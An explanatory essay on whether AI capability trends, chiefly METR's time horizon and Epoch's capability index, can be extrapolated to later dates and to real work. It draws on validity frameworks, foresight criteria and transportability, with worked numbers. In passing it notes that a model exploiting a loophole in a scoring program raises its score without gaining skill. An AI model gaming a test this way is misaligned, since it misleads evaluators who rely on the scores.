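# The Validity of Extrapolating AI Capability Trends Across Benchmarks and Deployment Settings

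## What is being extrapolated when an AI trend is projected?

An AI capability trend is a curve fitted to the measured performance of successive AI models, plotted against their release dates or the computation used to train them. Some of these curves have risen steadily enough for years that forecasters extend them to future models. Forecasters often also extend them from the measured tasks to other tasks, other tests or paid work.

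The best-known projection of this kind comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software task AI systems could complete about half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the doubling continues and the results generalise to real-world software work, then between mid-2028 and mid-2031 systems will reach tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). This projection extends the trend forward in time and sideways from the tested tasks to real-world work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart behind it for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up.

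Forecasters may project an AI trend from one setting to another. The source setting is the benchmark or context where the trend was measured, and the target setting is the one to which they project it.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and frontier models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The tasks can be small or large. In the collection that Kwa and colleagues assembled, a person needs three seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script, and about eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

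A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, which is the software, tools and instructions through which the model runs on a task. One harness may let the model execute code, read the error messages and try again, while another accepts only its first answer. A change in how a model is tested can therefore change its score even if the model stays the same. When METR (2026), the nonprofit behind the chart, switched evaluation software and revised its task collection at the same time, its estimates for the same models shifted somewhat.

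Most trends include only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release. Such a curve describes the best available system, which may be more capable than what a typical office uses. Developers have improved frontier models partly by scaling, which means increasing training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), model size or data. They can also use inference scaling, which means applying more compute when the model is in use, for instance by letting it reason at length before it answers.

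Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long trends because they stop being useful once models ace them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a "saturated" test is replaced by a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. The two most used trend measures address this differently. METR measures the difficulty of tasks by the time humans take to complete them, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, links many benchmarks statistically.

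### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues paid experienced programmers and machine-learning engineers to do the tasks against the clock. They then ran each AI agent (a model plus its harness) on the same tasks about eight times, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

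p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, computed as the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and β describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure estimates h and β separately for each agent. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because σ(0) is one half, a task exactly as long as the horizon has a predicted success rate of 50%.

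A hypothetical agent has a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86. On a 24-minute task, log h − log t is log 5, or 1.61 using natural logarithms. Multiplying by β gives 1.38, so the predicted success rate, σ(1.38), is about 80%. On a ten-hour task, the difference is −1.61 and the predicted success rate is about 20%. A successor with a four-hour horizon and the same β would have a predicted success rate of about 31% on the ten-hour task, so doubling the horizon is a real gain but can look modest on any one task.

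METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third and had mixed results on the rest.

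To get a trend, Kwa and colleagues regressed log h on release date. A straight line means exponential growth, and its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) made a projection from a record horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so she multiplied by a little less than four and got somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one.

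Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the collection held few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

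### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks, without using human working time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D, through the same S-shaped function as before: score = σ(α(C − D)). The extra term α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

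A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. This works because different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks X and Y, and another on Y and Z, their results on Y put both models and all three benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Epoch has since changed the statistical method, and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

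Claude Fable 5.2 holds the current record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, so only differences between models are meaningful. Using a single score also assumes that one number can represent a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues themselves regard as a simplification. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

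Analysts often convert between capability scores and time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their conversion, the frontier's yearly gain in score was equivalent to the horizon doubling every four to five months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a rule of thumb of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon. He also reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Such an estimate is already an extrapolation from one measure to another, even though it concerns current models.

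### Four inferences and four kinds of validity

Predicting from rising benchmark scores that AI systems will do a particular kind of work by a particular date requires several inferences. Social scientists distinguish four kinds of validity, each of which corresponds to one of these inferences.

1. Scores rose at a particular rate. *Statistical conclusion validity* is whether the data support the claimed association and its stated size and uncertainty. For the time horizon the association is between release date and log h, and the claim is the 207 days with their interval. Analysts disagree about how best to fit the curve.
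2. The ability rose, and not only the score. *Construct validity* is whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A model that exploits a loophole in the scoring program gets a higher score with no gain in skill. The units can mislead too: Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.
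3. A known cause produced the rise, and that cause will persist. *Internal validity* is whether an observed change was caused by what it is attributed to. If scaling drove the curve, a forecast depends on the future supply of compute. If better methods did, it depends on the supply of ideas.
4. The improvement will show up in the work in question. *External validity* is whether a finding holds for other tasks, models, settings or times.

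The inference about causes is the easiest to skip because a trend line can be extended without one. It matters most when the pace changes. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the models' scores on the company's in-house index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and, as of October 2026, attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Someone who accepts that attribution would project a different trend from the same data than someone who credits a one-off burst of new methods.

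Critics have focused most on external validity. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks. This suggests that the rate of improvement may carry over to messier work even though the level of performance does not.

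### Level and growth rate

The level is how well models perform at one date, and the growth rate is how fast that performance improves. Either can carry over to a target setting without the other, and these two cases have very unequal effects on a forecast.

Suppose the horizon in the target setting is k times shorter than on the benchmark but doubles just as often. Then the target trails the benchmark by a fixed delay, the time it takes to grow k-fold:

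delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

With k = 50 and a doubling time of four months, log₂(50) is 5.64 and the delay is about 23 months. Even a large error in k changes the delay modestly, because doubling k adds one doubling time, here four months.

A difference in growth rate, by contrast, widens the gap over time. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in five years and grows about 33,000-fold. A work horizon that doubles every 20 months doubles three times and grows 8-fold. The table starts from an invented benchmark horizon of ten hours and a work horizon 50 times shorter.

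| Months from now | Benchmark, doubling every 4 months | Work, doubling every 4 months | Work, doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 320 hours | 6.4 hours | 24 minutes |
| 40 | 10,240 hours | 205 hours | 48 minutes |
| 60 | 327,680 hours | 6,554 hours | 96 minutes |

The benchmark column ends at more than 150 years of full-time work, which is a reason for caution about extending exponentials far into the future. The two work columns are more useful to compare because both start at 12 minutes. Work reaches today's benchmark level in just under two years with equal growth, but takes more than nine with slow growth.

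Several measured gaps seem to be differences in level, not growth rate. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but their doubling times were nearly identical, at 204 and 207 days respectively. Horizons also depend on whose completion times are used to measure task length. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute horizons. But growth rates can also differ between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, another collection of software tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspect that the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench Verified explain part of the difference.

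The same split applies to measurement errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

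Comparing a benchmark with real work at a single date therefore shows only the gap in level. The 12 minutes in the table are equally consistent with both futures. Estimating the growth rate in the target setting requires measurements there at several dates, using the same method each time.

Such series have only begun to appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons at 80% success in real research work are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates imply, and are growing much more slowly. Google's data cover a single period, so they can support only the claim about length. For the claim about growth, Naam relies on OpenAI's figures from June to October, about four months, in which horizons would have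 doubled only once even on the benchmark trend.

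## What do social research and foresight require of such a projection?

Educational researchers faced this problem decades before anyone measured language models. When an experiment showed that a teaching method raised test scores in one school, officials elsewhere wanted to know whether it would work in their schools too. Social scientists developed criteria for such cases that also suit an AI projection's claim about causes and its extension to other tasks. The nearest criteria for extending the projection into the future come from foresight, the study of possible futures.

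### From two kinds of validity to four

The psychologist Donald Campbell set out threats to internal and external validity in 1957. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) checked 16 research designs against 12 such threats. They considered an experiment uninterpretable without internal validity, and warned that design features that strengthen internal validity often weaken external validity. METR's tasks involve a similar trade-off, since being self-contained makes comparisons between models fair but also makes the tasks unlike most jobs.

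Campbell and Stanley treated each threat to validity as a rival explanation of the result. A control group makes one rival implausible, though it does not prove that the treatment worked. Similarly, if several studies point the same way and each has a different weakness, a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each study. Time horizons and the ECI both show rapid growth, and their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real, because only time horizons depend on human working times. But it cannot rule out a weakness they share, such as a reliance on tasks with checkable answers.

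The Incidental Economist's *Methods* counts 12 threats to validity in Campbell's 1957 article, 33 in a 1979 book by Thomas Cook and Campbell, and 37 in its 2002 successor. Cook and Campbell also split the two kinds of validity into four, separating statistical conclusion validity from internal validity, and construct validity from external validity.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, explain the second separation as the difference between representation and extrapolation. Representation is the step from the particulars of a study to the general terms that describe them. In one of their examples, nurses at a Montreal hospital gave surgery patients a tour and some basic facts, and the researchers recorded ten outcomes, including painkiller use. A reader who concludes that patient education promotes recovery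 is describing these particulars in general terms. If only the facts helped, "patient education" is too broad a name for the cause.

Names can also be wrong. Shadish and colleagues open their chapter on validity with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans got the answers right by responding to the researchers' subtle cues about when to start and stop, not by doing arithmetic.

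Extrapolation concerns whether a causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments or outcomes. For example, if a preschool programme improved the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis, would a similar programme improve the maths scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas? The second case differs from the first but is no broader. For AI, calling a coding score "software engineering ability" is representation, while expecting similar progress in an insurer's claims department is extrapolation.

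Shadish and colleagues think that all causal relationships depend on context to some degree, because a cause usually needs other conditions to be in place. In the 1990s a Boston team reported that the drug Endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect at first, even with drugs shipped from the Boston laboratory. They succeeded only after travelling there to learn how to make, store, handle and inject the drug. AI evaluators have a similar problem with harnesses, because nobody has a full list of the details that matter.

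### Threats to a trend measured over time

The time series is the closest to an AI capability trend of the designs that Campbell and Stanley assess. A researcher measures the same thing repeatedly, introduces a change partway through, and looks for a break in the series. If an iron bar weighs the same for months and then loses weight after a bath in nitric acid, the acid is the obvious explanation. A jump after the change is poor evidence that the change caused it if there were similar jumps before.

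Most AI capability curves contain no such change. A release date is only a proxy for everything developers altered between one model and the next, and has no causal effect itself. Internal validity becomes an issue when someone attributes the curve, or a bend in it, to a particular cause such as scaling. Four of the threats then matter most.

| Threat | What it means | Counterpart in an AI trend |
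|---|---|---|
| History | Other events happen between the measurements | Developers find better training methods in the same months in which they add compute |
| Instrumentation | The measuring device or the scorers change | An evaluator switches software or tasks partway through the series |
| Selection | The groups under comparison contain different kinds of people | Every point is a different model, included because it was the best of its date |
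| Testing | Taking a test changes later scores on it | Developers train new models on data that include published test questions |

Campbell and Stanley identify history as the clearest weakness of the time series, and isolation as the remedy. They remark that Pavlov's experiments on dogs would have been much less convincing on a busy street corner than in a soundproof laboratory. AI development is closer to the street corner, because a new frontier model can differ from its predecessor in size, data, training method and harness at once, and the public often learns little about any of these.

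On instrumentation, they advise keeping a somewhat outdated measure rather than replacing it at the moment of the change under study. AI evaluators can do this only until the old benchmark saturates. The next best option is to run the old and new versions on the same models and see how much the estimates change, which is possible for METR's two versions.

Campbell and Stanley could rule out selection effects in a time series as long as the same people took part throughout. An AI trend never meets that condition. Choosing the best model at each date also risks what they call statistical regression, in which people selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when tested again. Part of a record-breaking model's score is probably due to luck. This doesn't affect the growth rate if luck adds about the same amount at every date. But if luck adds more over time, for instance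 because only a few tasks are still hard enough to separate the leading models, the curve will look steeper than it should.

The same distinction applies to the other threats. Training on test questions raises scores, but it raises the growth rate only if each generation of models benefits more than the last.

Campbell and Stanley also insist that, before looking at the series, researchers name the supposed cause and how long they expect its effect to take to appear. Otherwise they can pick the most dramatic shift and search for whatever came before it. This bears on METR's view that the use of AI in research explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The case for that view is stronger to the extent that people predicted the acceleration and its timing, rather than finding an explanation afterward, because in a busy industry some plausible cause precedes almost any change in the trend.

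### Grounds for generalising

In principle, a researcher could justify generalising by drawing people, treatments, measures and settings at random from the full range of each. Shadish and colleagues note that researchers rarely do this. The people in charge of many settings refuse to take part, and in a fast-moving field nobody has a complete list of treatments to draw from. AI forecasters face a further problem, since no sample can include next year's models.

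Scientists still generalise, and Shadish and colleagues find that they rely on five principles to do so. The first is surface similarity, or how much the study resembles the target. A benchmark built from real software repositories looks more like a programmer's job than a set of puzzles does. Such resemblance is easy to judge, but people can easily overrate it because the benchmark may leave out the colleagues and unwritten conventions that shape the job.

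Two further principles concern differences between the study and the target. Ruling out irrelevancies means showing that a difference doesn't change the result, and making discriminations means finding the differences that do. A feature can affect the level of performance without affecting its growth rate, as task messiness seemed to in the study by Kwa and colleagues. A forecaster who cares only about the growth rate could provisionally ignore messiness within the range those tasks covered.

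The fourth principle concerns the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Estimating a model's success on three-hour tasks from its results on two-hour and four-hour tasks is interpolation, which is fairly safe. Extrapolation goes beyond the measured range and is much riskier. The projection that AI systems will complete month-long tasks around 2030 extrapolates beyond both the dates and the task lengths in the data.

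The fifth principle is causal explanation. Someone who knows why an effect occurs can predict where else it will occur, even in settings that look unfamiliar. Suppose models have improved at coding mainly because they can run their code, see the errors and try again. Progress should then carry over to other work with quick and reliable feedback, such as checking a formal proof. It should carry over less well to work where mistakes surface months later, even if that work is also coding. Such an explanation can outweigh surface similarity, but it needs its own evidence, and researchers still dispute what explains AI trends.

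### What foresight researchers evaluate

In *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*, Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015) judge statements about the future by the arguments for them, because nobody can check such a statement before its date arrives. Until then, the best available knowledge is a well-argued belief. They apply their criteria to a "Futures Map", on which a trend is one path. The map describes all the relevant futures that a study has identified, with their timing, desirability and connections to the present.

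Kuusi and colleagues repeat a question that Andrew Stirling asked at a conference in 2014: "Why do we need a map if there is only one road?" They do not count a study as futures research if it selects recent facts that favour one future and ignores similar facts that favour another. This is a demanding standard for a trend projection.

In their scheme, internal validity concerns the research process. Researchers should organise it well, state its purpose openly and choose methods that suit the period they are studying. External validity concerns the resulting map, and Kuusi and colleagues propose six practical criteria for it. These criteria apply to an AI trend as follows.

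1. *The map covers a wide range of possible futures that might be relevant.* A single extended line covers one. A forecaster could add a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips and an acceleration caused by AI systems doing more of the research.
2. *It identifies the most important of these futures.* Importance depends on the user. An employer may care most about the likeliest path over three years, and a security agency about an unlikely but sudden jump.
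3. *Its futures cover all kinds of causally relevant facts.* Past scores are only one kind. The supply of compute, the cost of running models and the pace at which workplaces change are others.
4. *It interprets those facts with as few scenarios as possible.* A fitted line does well here, because one slope summarises the results of many models.
5. *Many kinds of users can understand and use it.* Hours of human work are a familiar unit, although readers easily misinterpret a time horizon.
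6. *Its key users can understand and benefit from it.* An insurer gains little from a time horizon for software tasks until someone relates it to the handling of claims.

No map can do best on all six criteria, and the first and fourth conflict. One map is better than another overall only if it does better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Neither a bare trend line nor a rich set of scenarios is better overall, because the line does better on economy and the scenarios do better on range. The choice between them depends on the decision. A single line may be enough for next year's software budget, but it is a poor basis for a law meant to last 20 years.

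Researchers who build scenarios use two further criteria, traceability and consistency. A scenario is traceable if outsiders can see what its makers assumed about future developments, how they connected those developments, how they put each scenario together, and why they chose that set of scenarios over another. METR's trend is fairly traceable, since an outsider such as ErnestScribbler could rerun the analysis with different assumptions. A forecast that relies on a company's internal index is harder to trace.

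Consistency means that the parts of a projection do not contradict each other. If a forecaster extends a trend driven by compute but expects compute to stop growing, they need to explain what will replace that growth. The numbers must also match the description of what AI will be able to do. Anyone who projects a horizon of 150 working years should be able to describe a task that would take one person that long. A projection can be consistent in both ways and still be wrong, because all of its assumptions can be mistaken.

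### Should a forecast be judged by whether it came true?

There are several objections to judging a projection by its outcome. The outcome is known too late to help people who must decide now. A set of scenarios describes several futures, of which at most one can happen, so most scenarios in even a good set will not come true. An event with a 20% probability will sometimes occur, and its occurrence does not show that 20% was a bad estimate.

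People also respond to forecasts. If a government reads that AI systems will soon be able to carry out cyberattacks and restricts the models in time, the attacks may never come, and the forecast will look wrong even though it helped prevent them. Some foresight researchers therefore prefer to ask whether users later regret the choices they based on a study. This test is also flawed, because users won't regret relying on a careless forecast if they get lucky.

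These objections are stronger for scenarios than for trend projections. An extrapolated AI trend gives a quantity and a date, and the next test often comes within months. For example, evidence can count against Cotra's estimate of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. One miss proves little, but a long run of forecasts made by the same method can show whether the method works. Process criteria are the only ones available for a claim about 2040, but for a claim about next year they supplement the record of earlier forecasts. A forecaster who uses them instead of that record is avoiding an available test.

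### The same words with different meanings

AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of validity from a third field, psychological and educational testing. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, list five main forms for AI evaluation: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity. Internal validity is not among them. They stress that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

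The three literatures use "internal" and "external" as follows.

| Source | Internal validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|
| Shadish and colleagues | The supposed cause produced the observed change | The causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes |
| Kuusi and colleagues | The researchers organised the study well and used sound methods | The resulting map of possible futures is a good one |
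| Salaudeen and colleagues | Not on their list | The evaluation generalises across environments or settings |

If a reviewer wrote that a projection has internal but not external validity, a social scientist would understand that scaling did raise scores on the benchmark but would not do so elsewhere. A foresight researcher would understand that the forecasters worked carefully but left out important futures. A reader relying on Salaudeen and colleagues could interpret only the lack of external validity, which would mean that the benchmark results do not hold in other settings.

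A forecaster can satisfy the foresight meaning of internal validity by documenting every step, consulting widely and publishing all the data. These practices don't show that scaling caused the trend, though they are likely to be mistaken for evidence that it did.

Another mistake is to conclude that a causal relationship doesn't hold in both settings because their scores differ. Suppose ten times more training compute raises success from 40% to 60% on a benchmark and from 10% to 30% in an office. The scores differ, but the effect of compute is a gain of 20 percentage points in both settings. Two settings can also have identical scores today even though extra compute helps in only one of them.

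### Transportability

*Campbell's and Rubin's Perspectives on Causal Inference* contrasts two ways of working. Campbell looked for threats and added design features to remove them, while the statistician Donald Rubin specified precisely the possible outcomes for each participant. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim brought similar precision to external validity. They call an effect transportable if someone can compute it for a new population from the original study plus some facts about the new population. In the simplest case the formula is:

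P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

P refers to the source setting and P\* to the target setting. The outcome is y, and do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately rather than observing it. The feature z changes the effect of x and is more common in one setting than in the other. To calculate the outcome in the target, researchers measure the outcome in the source separately for each value of z, find out how common each value is in the target, and average the source results weighted by the target's proportions.

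In an invented example, y is success on a task, x is the choice between this year's model and next year's, and z is whether the task is low-context or high-context. Low-context tasks include everything needed to do them, while high-context tasks depend on unwritten knowledge about an organisation. Low-context tasks make up 80% of the benchmark and 30% of the tasks in an office.

| Model | Low-context tasks | High-context tasks | Benchmark (80/20 mix) | Office (30/70 mix) |
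|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Next year's | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

The office figure for this year is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. Success rises by 18 percentage points on the benchmark and by 13 in the office, even though the same models are used and their success rate on each kind of task is the same in both settings. The difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks, which affects the rate of growth because low-context tasks improve by 20 points and high-context tasks by only 10. If both kinds had improved by 10 points, success would have risen by 10 points under any mix, and only the levels would have differed.

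Which setting improves faster also depends on how improvement is measured. In percentage points, the benchmark improves faster. Relative to its starting value, the success rate grows more in the office (37%) than on the benchmark (30%), but the failure rate falls more on the benchmark (45%) than in the office (20%). Anyone who reports that a growth rate does or does not carry over therefore has to specify which measure they used.

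A changing mix of tasks can even hide progress. Suppose the office first gives the AI an 80/20 mix and, pleased with the results, moves to a 30/70 mix a year later. The recorded success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.48, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

The formula holds only under certain conditions, the most important being that tasks with the same z have the same success rate in both settings. If the office's high-context tasks depend on more obscure knowledge than the benchmark's, and both models succeed on only 10% of them, the true office figures are 0.28 and 0.34. The real gain is then 6 points, but the formula gives 13. Dividing tasks more finely would fix this, but researchers have to know which division matters.

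Evaluators can also misread the way they have grouped their tasks. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, says that extrapolating from similar characteristics is often reasonable. It also warns that when an effect differs between groups that were not randomly assigned, an unobserved factor may be responsible. For example, high-context tasks may also be longer, and models might fail them because of their length. EGAP's preferred remedy is to vary the feature independently. An evaluator could give models the same task with and without the background documents, although this costs more and needs more runs.

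The source must also contain every kind of task found in the target. A benchmark with no high-context tasks would show success rising from 0.7 to 0.9, but it would not measure the 0.2 and 0.3 success rates on high-context tasks, and reweighting could not supply them. Researchers must also know the proportions of each kind of task in the target, and the choice of model must not alter those proportions. If employees hand over harder work because the new model is better, the old proportions give the wrong answer.

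How easily an effect can be measured also depends on which intervention do(x) stands for in the formula. An evaluator can measure the effect of choosing a newer model fairly easily, by swapping one finished model for another and keeping the tasks and harness fixed. The effect of scaling is much harder to isolate, because two commercial models almost never differ in compute alone.

Finally, the formula transports results from one setting to another but does not forecast them. The 0.9 and 0.3 for next year's model were given, but a forecaster would have to estimate them by extending a separate trend for each kind of task.

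## How well is the growth rate known?

Extrapolating a trend to another year or setting requires a growth rate. The usual choice is METR's doubling time, which METR has revised as it added models and tasks. The longest and shortest published values differ by a factor of more than two.

### From human attempts to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues combined 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

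Many tasks are variants of one another, so each task's weight in fitting a model's success curve is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine similar tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

A reader can roughly check the slope of the resulting trend line by hand. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 3,300-fold, or doubled 11.7 times, in 2,253 days, which is one doubling every 193 days. The regression, which also uses the models in between, gives 207 days.

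The last step is a bootstrap, which imitates collecting the data again. It draws task families at random from the original list, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. Every horizon and the slope are then recalculated from this new sample. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the doubling times as their published confidence interval. The interval accounts for the chance selection of these tasks over similar ones. It doesn't account for different kinds of tasks or a future change in the growth rate, which the researchers considered the larger uncertainties in their forecast.

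### Why METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still stood by the long-run slope, which he considered one of the most important numbers in the original paper.

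His confidence rests partly on the fact that models share the errors in their measured horizons. Tasks that take people equally long differ widely in how hard they are for models. If a collection happens to contain two-hour tasks that are easy for models, every capable model's horizon comes out too long, but because the error is shared, it hardly changes the slope.

The horizons also span a factor of several thousand, so an error in any one of them has a limited effect on the estimated growth rate. Kwa thinks it doesn't matter for the result whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. Using only GPT-2 and o3, the doubling time would be 165 days with the first value and 203 days with the second. Including the other models in the regression shrinks this noticeable difference.

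Neither argument applies to errors that grow with task length. If the recorded times are accurate for short tasks but too high for long ones, they inflate newer models' horizons more than older models', and the line becomes too steep. Both arguments are also weaker over short periods, when horizons grow less and fewer models appear. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart. The essay treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet as obviously more capable, yet METR's intervals for the two models overlap substantially. The overlap somewhat overstates the problem, because part of the error shared by the two estimates cancels in a comparison.

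### Doubling times by window

When METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for three windows. The last column of the table shows how long, at each new doubling time, the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, to 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month. That growth requires log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings.

| Models included | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks | From 12 to 167 hours |
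|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 11 months |

With the original paper's doubling time of 207 days, the increase would take 26 months. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would be complete by January 2027 at the fastest rate and by April 2028 at the slowest.

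The starting point adds as much uncertainty as the growth rate. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecast that starts at 66 hours and uses the fastest rate reaches 167 hours in four months, while one that starts at 5.3 hours and uses a doubling time of 196.5 days takes 32 months. Forecasters can reduce this uncertainty by starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model.

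The two suites give similar growth rates since 2019 partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested on the new tasks. The comparison since 2023 is more informative, and it shows faster estimated growth on the new tasks. The trend line is steeper because the estimated horizons of two early models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the later models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

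The new value of 130.8 days is just inside the old interval, which starts at 129, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the suites shared no tasks. The interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new draw of tasks. Because 155 tasks are in both suites, the two results should be closer than that. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks are included.

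It is unclear whether progress sped up around 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they had little confidence in a trend from 2024 and 2025 alone, which rested on seven frontier models. Few tasks separated those models. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. Analysts also chose 2024 as the start of the faster period only after seeing the data.

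### Missing human times and a low ceiling

The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the old one. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. In his January note, Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Such an error affects the growth rate more when the window is short. Suppose the estimated task lengths are twice the true lengths, and that this adds one doubling to the newest model's horizon. Over two years at 88.6 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 8.2 times. Removing the false doubling lengthens the doubling time by 14%, to 101 days. Over seven years at 196.5 days per doubling, removing one of the 13 doublings lengthens it by only 8%.

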